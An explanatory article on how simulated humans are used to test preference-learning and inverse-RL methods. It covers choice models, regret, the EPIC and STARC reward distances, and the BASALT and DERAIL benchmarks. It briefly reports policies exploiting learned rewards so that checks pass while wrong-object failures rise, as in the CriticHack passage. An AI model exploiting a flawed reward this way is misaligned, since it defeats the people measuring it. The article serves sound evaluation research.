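# Testing value-learning and preference-inference methods in simulation: which failures it reveals

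## How a simulated test of preference learning works

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from evidence such as their choices, demonstrations or ratings. Engineers use it when they cannot write a goal down directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Nobody has a formula that defines a good scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted.

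A preference-learning method can infer people's preferences incorrectly, and the error is hard to detect with real people because nobody has a list of their true preferences to check the result against. In a simulated test, the experimenter writes a set of preferences into a program, the simulated human, which then answers the method's questions. The method receives only the answers, and the experimenter can compare the preferences it infers with those written into the program. Whether the test exposes a faulty method when the inferred preferences are wrong and how far its result applies to real people are separate questions, and both depend on the details of the set-up.

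### Rewards, policies and evidence

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy, the rule that picks the action, as a mapping from states to actions, which may fix one action per state or give each action a probability. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the return is the sum of those numbers over a run. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

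Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and looks for behaviour. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly and has an expert's routes to learn from. A robot that only copies the expert's turns has nothing to follow at an intersection the expert never visited, but one that infers that the expert favours roads with high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a route anywhere. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, however, so every method in this family needs some extra principle for choosing among them. A reward of zero for everything, for example, fits any behaviour, because it makes all routes equally good.

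In preference-based learning, a person watches two short clips of the agent and indicates which is better, and the method fits a reward function to these choices. This works for tasks that people can judge but cannot demonstrate, such as steering a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

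### From a preference to a choice

Neither approach gets anywhere without a human model, an assumption about how preferences produce behaviour. If people always chose what they liked best, a single answer would settle which of two clips is worth more, but people slip, and a method that took every answer as final would learn the slips too. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann choice rule, under which better options are more likely and no option is impossible:

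P(choosing c) = exp(β · u(c)) / [sum of exp(β · u(x)) over all options x]

Here u(c) is the worth of option c to the person, and β, the rationality coefficient, measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 every choice is random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always picking the best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) derives the rule by assuming that the person perceives each option's worth with some random error, then picks the option that looks best. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the formula above.

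With two options the rule reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Write R(A) and R(B) for the total reward in clips A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [R(A) − R(B)]))

The probability that a person prefers one clip to another depends only on the difference in reward between them, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. Suppose a person values each parcel a robot delivers at +10 and each vase it breaks at −20. Clip A shows two deliveries, clip B shows one, and no vase breaks in either, so the difference in reward is 10. The person then prefers A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−10β)), which is about 73 percent when β = 0.1 and above 99.99 percent when β = 1.

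β and the rewards appear in the formula only as a product. A careful person with mild preferences can therefore give the same pattern of answers as a careless person with strong ones, and a researcher cannot tell them apart, however many comparisons they collect. According to the survey, estimating β requires a calibration task in which the researcher already knows what the person wants. In a simulated test, the experimenter knows β because they set it.

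### The loop

The experimenter first writes the ground-truth reward. For the delivery robot, this is a line of code that gives +10 for every parcel it delivers and −20 for every vase it breaks.

A program standing in for the human then compares two clips of the robot at work by adding up the ground-truth reward in each, and picks one. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a standard set of tasks for comparing preference-based methods, starts from a "perfectly rational" teacher that always picks the clip with the higher total. It also defines noisier teachers, including one that draws its answers from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Suppose the delivery robot's simulated human is a Bradley-Terry teacher with β = 0.1, the learner is given this model of the teacher, and all the clips come from corridors without vases.

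The learner then fits a reward to the simulated human's answers. For each comparison, it computes the probability that a candidate reward assigns to the chosen answer and takes the negative logarithm as a penalty. In the example above, when the simulated human picks the clip with two deliveries, the true reward has a penalty of 0.31 (for 73 percent), while a candidate that gives parcels no weight has a penalty of 0.69 (for 50 percent). The learner adjusts the candidate to make the total penalty over all comparisons, called the cross-entropy loss, as small as it can.

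Let the candidate reward be p per parcel plus v per vase. The difference between two clips is then

p × (difference in parcels) + v × (difference in vases),

and since no clip contains a vase, the last term is always zero. Enough comparisons will pin p down near 10. They put no constraint on v whatever: −20 fits the answers perfectly, and so do 0 and +50. The learner settles on 0 because it started there, or because its fitting procedure pulls unused weights towards zero, as many do. The learned reward is +10 per parcel and 0 per vase.

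Next, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy on the learned reward. The robot becomes good at delivering parcels and cuts through the hall with the vases whenever that saves time.

The last step is scoring. The experimenter runs the trained policy and adds up the ground-truth reward it collects, which the learner has never had access to. A raw total is hard to read, because a low one might only mean that the task is difficult. Lee and colleagues therefore divide it by the return of an agent that trained on the ground-truth reward directly:

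normalised return = average return after preference learning / average return after training on the ground-truth reward

On a task with positive returns, a value near 1 means that the agent lost little return by learning the reward from comparisons. How badly the delivery robot scores on such a measure depends on how many vases are on its route.

Most published methods repeat these steps in a loop. In the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, which later work used as its template, three processes run at the same time. The policy acts and trains on the current reward estimate; the system selects pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and sends them out for comparison; and the system continually refits the reward estimate to every comparison so far. It keeps several reward estimates and selects the pairs on which they differ most. In the simulated runs, a "synthetic oracle"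 immediately answers each query in favour of the clip with more total reward, or declares a tie if the totals are equal. The test environments were eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, all with a built-in reward function. The oracle used that reward to answer queries and the researchers used it to score the agent, which never received it.

Many simulated tasks end early when something goes wrong, such as when a walking robot falls over. Christiano and colleagues noticed that the ending itself reveals the goal, so they removed it. If the delivery robot's simulation stopped whenever a vase broke, the robot would lose all its later parcels, so it would learn to steer round vases even if its learned reward for breaking them was 0. The method would then appear to have learned a preference against breaking vases when it had not.

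The learner's human model also included a 10 percent chance of a random answer, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. The oracle makes no mistakes, so the template contains a small mismatch between the human model and the simulated human.

Gathering comparisons throughout training also matters. When Christiano and colleagues gathered them only at the start, the reward estimate captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and they repeated the same rally endlessly.

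The template is still in use. *RIME* (2024), a method for coping with unreliable answers, takes its scripted teachers from B-Pref, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) extends the use of scripted teachers from comparisons to other kinds of feedback. However, *Preference Transformer* (2023) warns that scores obtained with scripted teachers can be misleading.

### Why researchers simulate

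A single experiment with people is affordable, but repeating it many times is expensive. Christiano and colleagues needed between half an hour and five hours of human time per run. They estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, not far from the 25 dollars they paid for computing. B-Pref has four tasks, six simulated teachers and two main algorithms, and each of its results is based on ten runs. Testing every combination would take 480 training runs, and an hour of labelling for each would keep one person busy for twelve working weeks. A simulated teacher answers instantly, and it will answer in the same way next year, in another laboratory or for a rival method. With simulated feedback, Christiano and colleagues could average their results over three or five runs, while each of their curves for human feedback comes from one.

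Knowing the true reward function is probably the bigger advantage of simulation. Christiano and colleagues could measure success on tasks that had a reward function. They had none for teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, so they could only show a video and let readers judge. Lee and colleagues likewise say they use simulation because nobody has access to a real person's reward function.

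Failures also do no real damage in a sandbox, a simulation that can't affect anything outside itself. A simulated robot can break vases repeatedly while the experimenter finds out why.

### Where a wrong learned reward comes from

In this example, the delivery robot's learned reward is wrong about vases because of the evidence it learned from. Sometimes a learner has too few comparisons, and more of the same kind would correct the error. They wouldn't help here, because no number of clips like these would determine the value of a vase. In technical terms, the evidence does not identify the reward.

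*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which the agent starts from different places in training and testing. The agent had to reach a goal region on a small map and avoid a trap in the opposite corner, while a simulated user labelled its movements as good, unsafe or neutral. In training, it started near the goal and rarely went near the trap. In the test, it started on the trap's side of the map. The baseline methods, which asked the user only about movements the agent had made in training, identified none of the unsafe states, and their agents had a failure rate of 75 percent. The researchers' method used a model of the environment to generate hypothetical movements for the user to label, including some through the trap. It identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

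This result also shows that gaps in the evidence and flaws in the method can be hard to separate. The gap lies in the evidence if the experimenter gives the learner a fixed set of clips without vases, but it is at least partly due to the method if the method selects its own questions and never selected one about vases when it could have.

A wrong human model can do the same damage even when the clips include plenty of vases. Suppose the simulated human attends only to the second half of each clip. Clip A shows a vase breaking early and two deliveries late, while clip B shows one late delivery. The true totals are 0 for A and 10 for B, but the simulated human misses the vase and will usually pick A. A learner whose human model assumes full attention can explain a run of such answers only by concluding that breaking a vase loses less reward than delivering a parcel earns. More comparisons of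 this kind strengthen the wrong conclusion. If vases only ever break in the first half, the learner ends up with a penalty of 0 per vase, the same estimate as the robot with no evidence.

The method itself may also be at fault. A learner might have clips full of breakages and a correct human model, but a reward function whose only input is the number of parcels. That function cannot represent what the answers reveal about vases, so the learner would go equally wrong with a person who enjoyed seeing them smashed. This is a method failure in the strict sense because it would recur with other people and other preferences.

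All three robots drive through the same vases, so the learned reward alone does not show which fault produced it. In a simulation, the experimenter can repair one part at a time, by adding clips with vases or by giving the learner the exact rule the simulated human uses to answer, and see whether the error goes away. If it remains after both repairs, the method is the likely cause. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) makes a similar comparison between reward models trained on simulated answers and models trained on human ones. It attributes the difference to two causes: people mislabel clips, and what people want from a game may differ from what the game's score rewards. The second cause cannot arise with a simulated human, whose preferences are the ground truth by construction.

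## What a test can show when the learned preferences are wrong

The delivery robot's learned reward is +10 per parcel and 0 per broken vase, while the simulated human counts each broken vase as −20. The robot can follow one of two policies. Policy A cuts through the hall, delivers 10 parcels and breaks 4 vases. Policy B goes round the hall, delivers 7 parcels and breaks none. The robot picks A, and whether the experimenter notices the mistake depends on how they score the run.

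### Three ways to score the robot

| Score | Policy A | Policy B | Result for a robot that picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 100 | 70 | Best available |
| Outcome rule: "no vase broken" | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Ground-truth reward | 20 | 70 | Regret of 50 |

Scoring by the learned reward is circular. The robot chose A because the learned reward is higher there, so A will score higher whatever the simulated human thinks of vases. A low score would mean that reinforcement learning had failed to optimise the learned reward, but the score can't show whether that reward was right.

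The outcome rule catches the fault only because someone thought of vases when writing it. If the experimenter had written "at least six parcels delivered" instead, A would have passed. A rule like this also can't weigh trade-offs, such as broken vases against delivered parcels. A robot that broke one vase while delivering 50 parcels would fail, although the simulated human would value that run at 480 and policy B at 70.

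Even sensible checks can miss a fault that gets worse during training. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot policies trained on a learned visual reward to stack particular objects. Training turned some low-scoring failures into successes and others into stacks of the wrong object. The success rate therefore rose, and the reward model still distinguished successes from failures, so both usual checks passed while wrong-object failures became more common. The researchers found these failures by reading the simulator's state. A success rate counts stacking the wrong object and stacking nothing as equal failures, which is harmless only if the user minds them equally.

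The ground-truth reward gives A 20 points (100 for the parcels, minus 80 for the vases) and B 70. Regret is the best available policy's reward minus the chosen policy's, which here is 50. On the normalised scale from B-Pref, with B as the benchmark, the robot scores 20/70, or 0.29. The experimenter wrote the vase penalty, just as they might have written the rule, but the same line of code also produced the simulated human's answers. The penalty is therefore exactly what the learner was supposed to recover, and it determines how to weigh parcels against vases in every trade-off.

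Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, build a definition of alignment on regret. A policy π is ε-value aligned with a person whose reward function is R if

V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

where V\*(s) is the best return that any policy can expect from state s under R, and V^π(s) is the return that π can expect from there. "Every state" makes this stricter than regret from a single starting point. A robot that always starts at the depot might never go near a vase, and still do badly on the day someone switches it on in the hall.

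A simulated test is therefore still informative when the learned preferences are wrong, provided that the experimenter scores it by the ground truth. The regret of 50 shows that something went wrong, but not what it was.

### What a good policy can hide

The ground-truth score is usually the return of a policy trained on the learned reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that this score can mislead in both directions. If the learned reward is right but the reinforcement learning fails, the policy scores badly and the reward looks wrong. The opposite error, a good score for a wrong reward, is probably more worrying. Suppose a user prefers destination X to Y and Y to Z, but the agent has learned to rank them X, Z, Y. It goes to X and gets a perfect score. If X later becomes unreachable, it goes to Z, the place the user likes least.

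A test with the delivery robot can miss a wrong reward in the same way. Suppose a method learns +10 per parcel and −8 per vase. The learned reward is then 100 − 32 = 68 for policy A and 70 for B, so the robot picks B and its regret is zero. Any vase penalty above 7.5 would give this result. Now move the robot to a building with a third route, which delivers 8 parcels and breaks one vase. The learned reward for this route is 72, so the robot picks it over B. Its true reward is 60, so the same learned reward now leads to a regret of 10.

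Brown and colleagues define the aligned reward set as the rewards whose optimal policies are all optimal for the human too. An agent can behave perfectly even if its learned reward falls outside this set. In the extreme case, an agent that has learned an all-zero reward may happen to do the right thing, or anything else. Watching what an agent does is therefore a weak test, and Brown and colleagues show that a tester who can only ask an agent for its actions can't verify exact alignment. They also prove that if the agent acts rationally on its reward, a tester who can design environments needs only two to verify alignment across an infinite family of them.

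Gleave and colleagues ran an experiment in which testing only the policies trained alongside the learned rewards would have missed that the rewards were wrong. The agent was a point that had to get around a wall to reach a goal. One of the methods they tested, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trained a policy and a reward together from synthetic data. Two versions of this method produced policies with average returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as the −5.19 of an agent trained on the ground-truth reward. When the researchers trained new policies from scratch on the same two learned rewards, the returns were only −27.3 and −30.7. The learned rewards had been reasonable along the paths that the original policies took, but bad elsewhere.

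### Telling a faulty method from a wrong answer

Sound and faulty methods can both produce right or wrong rewards, so a single result doesn't show whether a method is sound. In the table below, a learned reward is right if it ranks policies in the same order as the ground truth does.

| Method | Learned reward | How it happens with the delivery robot | What the experimenter can change |
|---|---|---|---|
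| Sound | Right | The clips include vases and the learner knows how the simulated human answers | The result survives new ground truths and new buildings |
| Sound | Wrong | No clip contains a vase | Clips with vases remove the error |
| Faulty | Right | The learner can count only parcels, and this simulated human doesn't care about vases | A simulated human who does care brings out the fault |
| Faulty | Wrong | The learner can count only parcels, and this simulated human hates breakages | The error remains with better clips and an exact human model |

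The easiest thing to change is the amount of data. At β = 0.1, a sound learner that asks only once about two clips that differ by one delivery has a 27 percent chance of getting the wrong answer. If it asks 25 times, the chance that most of the answers are wrong drops below 1 percent. A tester can attribute an error that shrinks this way to chance, but one that stays the same size has some other cause, which more of the same data won't identify.

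*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example of an error that more data can't fix. The learner makes the standard assumption that a person judges a clip by the reward inside it. The simulated person also counts the future reward they expect after the clip ends, so they rate a clip highly if it ends with the robot at the customer's door, still holding the parcel. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the learned reward converges with growing data to the value function (the expected future reward from each state) plus a constant. A delivery robot with this reward may well prefer waiting at the door to handing over the parcel, because the reward treats the means as an end.

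In this case, replacing the simulated human with a program that judges clips only by the reward they contain removes the error, which shows that the error comes from a mismatch between the human model and the person.

Changing the ground truth is the best way to catch a faulty method that was right by luck. The experimenter might set the value of a vase to −50, then 0, then +5, and run the method again each time. A learner that can count only parcels returns 0 for the vase in every case, which is right only when the true value is 0. The clips must contain vases, because otherwise a sound method would also return 0 each time and would wrongly appear faulty.

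As the third route above shows, changing the building leaves the learned reward the same but changes which of its mistakes lead to worse behavior. Gleave and colleagues give a small example with two reward functions on a grid. Both have the same best route if every move succeeds, but if the agent sometimes slips sideways, one of them makes a detour worthwhile because the direct route runs along a cliff.

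Testing every combination of five ground truths, three simulated humans and two buildings takes 30 conditions, or 300 training runs at ten runs per condition. This is a better use of the simulated humans' instant answers than running one condition 300 times.

### Comparing the rewards themselves

In a simulation, the experimenter knows both the true and the learned reward functions and can compare them directly, without training a policy. The simplest check is whether they rank the same runs in the same order. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drew 1,000 random pairs of trajectories (records of an agent's states and actions) and checked whether the learned and true rewards favoured the same member of each pair. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well two such rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to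 −1 for opposite ones. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) argues for this measure because training a policy takes a lot of computation and finding an optimal one is intractable in the environments it covers. It adds that a policy's return reflects only the behaviour that a reward ranks highest, whereas the coefficient covers the whole ranking.

The coefficient depends on which trajectories go into it. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which introduces a method called R4, computed it on the trajectories that came up during training, so the results don't cover behaviour that no agent tried then. On a simulated walking task, R4 scored 0.72 and PEBBLE, an older method, scored 0.47. On a running task, R4 scored 0.60 and PEBBLE scored 0.88.

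Directly comparing the numerical values of two reward functions can mislead about whether they prefer the same policies. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but leaves all preferences between policies intact. Conversely, *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) notes that multiplying a reward function by a tiny positive number and by a tiny negative number gives two functions that are almost identical numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders.

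Potential shaping causes a further difficulty. Let Φ(s) be any function of the state, called a potential, and let γ be the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Shaping replaces the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state that follows action a. Suppose the delivery robot has a potential of 4 whenever it carries a parcel, and ignore discounting. It gets +4 when it picks a parcel up and 10 − 4 = 6 when it delivers it, which still makes 10. Whatever the potential pays out on the way into a state, it takes back on the way out. Over a long run only the starting state's potential is left, and the robot can't change where it started. So the two rewards look different and always favour the same policies.

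Gleave and colleagues designed the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore such differences. It begins by converting each reward function into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

E stands for an average, and the capital letters inside the brackets are states and actions drawn at random. The average reward for leaving s′ contains any shaping bonus for arriving there, with the opposite sign, so the two cancel. The second term does the same for s, and the last one removes any constant. EPIC then takes a large sample of transitions (single steps from one state to the next), computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over that sample, and converts it into a distance:

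D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The result is 0 if the two rewards rise and fall in perfect step, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

A simplified version with the delivery robot leaves out the standardising step and uses a sample in which 10 percent of transitions are deliveries, 10 percent are breakages and nothing happens in the rest. The ground-truth reward is +10 for a delivery and −20 for a breakage, while the learned reward is +10 for a delivery and 0 for a breakage. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.52 and the distance is 0.49. If only 1 percent of the transitions are breakages, the distance falls to 0.28. If there are no breakages in the sample, the distance is 0 and the learned reward counts as perfect.

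The test result therefore depends on the sample, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. They tested this with a reward called Mirage, which matches the ground truth except at one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the true goal does. The table shows their results for the maze. Returns closer to zero are better, and the last column is for the maze with the wall moved.

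| Reward | EPIC distance, random policy | EPIC distance, expert policy | EPIC distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
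| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance went with a good return in both mazes, whichever policy supplied the sample. Mirage is the exception. A random policy rarely reaches the false goal and an expert has no reason to go there, so with either policy Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any learned reward does. Only the mixture, which gets round the wall and then strays, revealed that Mirage was wrong. Gleave and colleagues built Mirage to break their own measure, and they note that any black-box check of a reward, including a trained policy, is informative only about the transitions that occur during the test.

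A broad sample also creates a problem. EPIC's standardising step pairs states at random, so it evaluates the learned reward on impossible jumps, such as from one end of the maze to the other. Gleave and colleagues see some merit in this, because a step that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that such jumps never appear in the learned reward's training data and that its values for them are inaccurate. The paper proposes DARD instead, which uses information about how the environment moves from state to state.

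STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances from Skalse and colleagues, also compares rewards in a particular environment. It removes one more difference that has no effect on preferences. Suppose crossing the hall breaks a vase half the time. A reward of −20 for a breakage and 0 for a safe crossing is then equivalent to −10 for every crossing, since the robot controls whether it crosses but not whether the vase breaks. STARC removes differences of this kind and those due to shaping, divides each reward function by its size, and measures the distance between the results. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards put all policies in the same order. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version that runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two rewards are unrelated and 1 means they order policies in opposite ways.

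The main attraction is a guarantee. Write J₁ for a policy's expected return under the ground truth R₁, and let π₁ and π₂ be two policies such that the learned reward R₂ rates π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂),

where U is a constant for the environment and the bracket is the gap between the best possible policy and the worst. A small distance therefore rules out a large loss, relative to what was at stake. Skalse and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some pair of policies exists on which the learned reward would go badly wrong. EPIC has an upper bound too, but it scales with the size of the reward numbers instead of the gap. Those numbers can be huge in places where no policy makes any difference, and Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives no guarantee of the relative kind. Gleave and colleagues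 had argued that no distance could bound regret from below in every environment: if actions have no effect, regret is always zero. STARC doesn't contradict this, because it is a different distance in each environment, and in that one it would be zero as well.

In practice the gain is moderate. Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance. In a simulated arm with continuous movements, they could only estimate the distance by sampling. The estimate was about 0.9 for a shaped copy of the ground truth, whose real distance is 0, and 1.7 for the exact opposite of the ground truth. The estimates put five hand-written rewards in the expected order, so they are useful for judging which of two methods came closer to the ground truth, but the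 size of an estimate is not a reliable measure of how wrong a reward is.

All of these distances require a ground-truth reward or a trustworthy stand-in for it. Gleave and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers could train one reward model on a very large set of human data and compare cheaper methods with it. Any errors in that model would affect the comparison.

### Why a small error can cost a lot

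A learned reward can fit held-out data well and still lead a robot to choose the wrong policy. For the robot whose clips all came from empty corridors, the fit can't test the value of a vase, because any value fits equally well. Adding a few vases to the clips doesn't help much. Suppose one clip in 1,000 shows a vase breaking, and the learned reward is off by 20 points on that clip and exact on all the others. The average error is 0.02 points per clip, compared with 10 points for a single parcel. Most researchers would consider that a very good fit, but the robot still picks policy A, breaks four vases and loses 50 points.

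In general, if the average error is e, a kind of behaviour that makes up a share p of the data can have an error as large as e/p. For the vases, that is 0.02/0.001 = 20. However low an average error a researcher requires, a disastrous mistake could go undetected if the behaviour it affects is rare enough. Training a policy then changes how often each behaviour occurs. Optimisation favours behaviour that the learned reward greatly overrates, so an event that made up a thousandth of the data can become part of the daily route. Skalse and colleagues explain this as distributional shift, since a test set can show a learned reward's accuracy only on data like its own, and optimisation necessarily moves away from such data.

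EPIC's regret bound includes the same idea as an explicit factor, K. For every transition, K must be at least as large as the ratio between how often an optimised policy makes that transition and how often it appears in the sample. If a transition makes up one in 1,000 of the sample and one in ten of what the robot ends up doing, K is at least 100, and the guarantee is at least 100 times weaker than with K = 1. Low error is reassuring only when the data cover the behaviour the optimiser will find, which is hard to know in advance.

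Overrating bad behaviour also does more harm than underrating good behaviour. If the learned reward underrates one good route, the robot takes another that is nearly as good, but if it overrates a terrible route, the robot takes the terrible one. *FOUNDER* (2025), which describes a system that turns written task descriptions into rewards, says of its own results that mistaking bad behaviour for good matters far more during policy learning than failing to recognise all of the good. An average that weights both errors equally will miss this difference, which matters more with harder optimisation and is the root of overoptimisation.

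### Does it matter that the researcher knows the answer?

Commenters on AI alignment forums have proposed a standard benchmark for value learning with a hidden score. People who have never played a certain video game would try to win it while the organisers recorded what they saw and did. A learning algorithm would get the recordings without the scores and then play the game, also without seeing a score, while the organisers counted its points. The players should be visibly bad at the game, so that an algorithm that only copied them would also do badly. In a harder version, the algorithm would be a second player that has to work out its partner's goal and help achieve it. Recordings of people playing Atari games already exist, and many papers on inverse reinforcement learning report similar tests with a bot as the demonstrator, though their setups differ. Telling players to maximise a score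 lets researchers test on real people with a known goal. The drawback, which also turned up in the Atari experiments with human labels, is that what players want from a game may differ from what it rewards.

One objection to the whole approach is that researchers can still see the true reward they hide from the learner, whereas no such reward is available outside the laboratory. They must choose settings for every method, such as how fast it learns or how strongly it pulls unused weights towards zero. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) proposed a contest in the game Minecraft without any reward function. Shah, its lead organiser, gave as one reason in his *Alignment Newsletter* that researchers may be overestimating these methods because they tune the settings on the true reward.

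In the delivery robot example, the clips contain no vases, so the learned value of a vase stays at its starting value, which the researcher sets. Suppose the researcher tries 0 and finds a regret of 50, then tries −10, finds a regret of 0, and publishes the second result. The method appears to have learned from the clips to avoid breaking vases, but the researcher supplied that preference by choosing the starting value with the better score.

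The objection is right about this, but a simulation can also detect the problem if the researcher fixes all settings before writing new ground truths. For a simulated human who minds each broken vase by only 2 points, policy A is worth 92 and B still 70. The tuned robot still avoids the hall, so its regret is now 22. Tuning mainly inflates scores, because people tune to make a method look better, so a high score after tuning may mean very little. Failure after tuning on the right answer is still evidence against a method, because the conditions were easier than those it will meet in use.

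Shah and colleagues also criticized test environments that reveal the goal, for example by ending an episode early when the agent fails. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, an agent given the same reward at every step scores 1,000 points, about a third of an expert's score, because staying upright happens to earn points. In many Atari games, agents driven by curiosity alone also score well, since a player who makes no progress gets stuck or dies. Minecraft, by contrast, allows so many goals that an agent can't guess the right one from the environment.

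The contest consisted of four tasks with short written descriptions, such as making a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it. Human judges were to watch videos of two agents and decide which had done better, and a rating system would turn their decisions into scores. Participants could use almost any technique but could not extract data from inside the simulator, because no such access exists in the real world. This rule removes the easy way to tune a method on the simulator's true state. However, in a forum thread on *BASALT*, an organiser admitted that someone could still use the simulator's internal details to choose settings, then include only those settings in the submitted code. The organisers might not catch it. If researchers used the tasks as a benchmark outside the contest, the organisers would rely on their honesty.

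Using human judges brings back the difficulty that simulation was meant to remove, because without a ground-truth reward it is impossible to calculate regret or an EPIC or STARC distance. A bad waterfall in Minecraft might come from a wrong learned reward or from an agent that can't handle a bucket. Shah and colleagues expected an evaluation to cost about 100 dollars per submission, and acknowledged that judges might overlook things that matter and that the reason for a low score could be unclear. For early development, they suggested simulated comparisons, with Boltzmann choices based on the built-in reward of a related Minecraft task about chopping trees.

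## Test worlds built to expose a particular fault

An environment much smaller than Minecraft can show where a fault lies if its designer makes the score depend on one particular fault and little else.

### Worlds with one difficulty each

In *DERAIL* (2020), Freire, Gleave and colleagues published what they believe was the first set of such environments for methods that learn from people. They compare their ten tasks to unit tests, which programmers use to check one small part of a program at a time. Each task should test a single ability or known mistake, so that a failure points to its cause (isolation). It should also be as simple as possible, so that it runs quickly and works with almost any method (parsimony). Together, the tasks should test enough different abilities that a method that passes them all has a good chance of working elsewhere (coverage). The simulated humans were ideal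 teachers, with demonstrations from an optimal expert and comparisons decided by the ground-truth reward. Freire and colleagues ran each method 15 times per task and scaled the average return so that random behaviour scored 0 and the expert scored 1.

The RiskyPath task has four states. The agent can reach the goal through a middle state for a reward of 1, or take a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state with a reward of −100. The shortcut's average reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5, so the expert always takes the safe route.

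Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method from 2008, can misread this behaviour because of its human model. It assumes that the probability of a whole run τ depends on its total reward R(τ):

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)).

This is the Boltzmann rule applied to entire runs, but a run includes luck as well as choices. The safe run and the lucky shortcut both have a total reward of 1, so both have a weight of e, about 2.7. The unlucky shortcut has a weight of e⁻¹⁰⁰, practically zero. Given the true reward, the model therefore predicts a demonstrator who takes the shortcut half the time and always gets lucky. If the agent earns reward for every step it spends at the goal, the lucky shortcut is the best run because it arrives sooner. A learner with this model may infer that the expert's reward favours the risky action.

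Freire and colleagues found that this method did badly on RiskyPath, while maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning did well. The second method models each choice using only what the demonstrator could know at the time, and treats chance events as outside the demonstrator's control. The two methods make the same predictions in a world without chance events, so no test there could distinguish them.

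EarlyTerm tests for a programming mistake. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Each step gives a reward of 1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode as soon as it can. Freire and colleagues tried three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a network to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's and rewards the agent for behaviour that the network mistakes for the expert's. Two matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random in EarlyTerm−, while the third did the reverse.

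Many programs of this kind wrongly treat the final state as worth zero. The agent will then prolong the episode if the learned reward is positive everywhere else, and cut it short if the reward is negative everywhere else, whatever the expert did. An experimenter who had only EarlyTerm+ would have given two of the three programs full marks despite this fault. Changing the sign of the ground-truth reward is enough to expose it. Tasks such as Hopper, in which a fall ends the episode, favour the same two programs.

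The method of Christiano and colleagues had a different problem with EarlyTerm. The implementation compared clips of equal length, and every step in that task has the same value, so every comparison was a tie. The learned reward stayed at its random initialization, and performance ranged from expert to random.

### A fault in how the method explores

Preference comparison had trouble with Branching, where it scored lower than the methods that learn from demonstrations. Branching is a path with ten junctions and two options at each. Only the goal at the end of the path gives any reward, and one wrong turn leads to a dead end, so an agent that chooses at random reaches the goal once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. Methods that learn from demonstrations can copy the expert's turns, but preference comparison can only learn that the goal is valuable after the agent has reached it, in practice several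 times.

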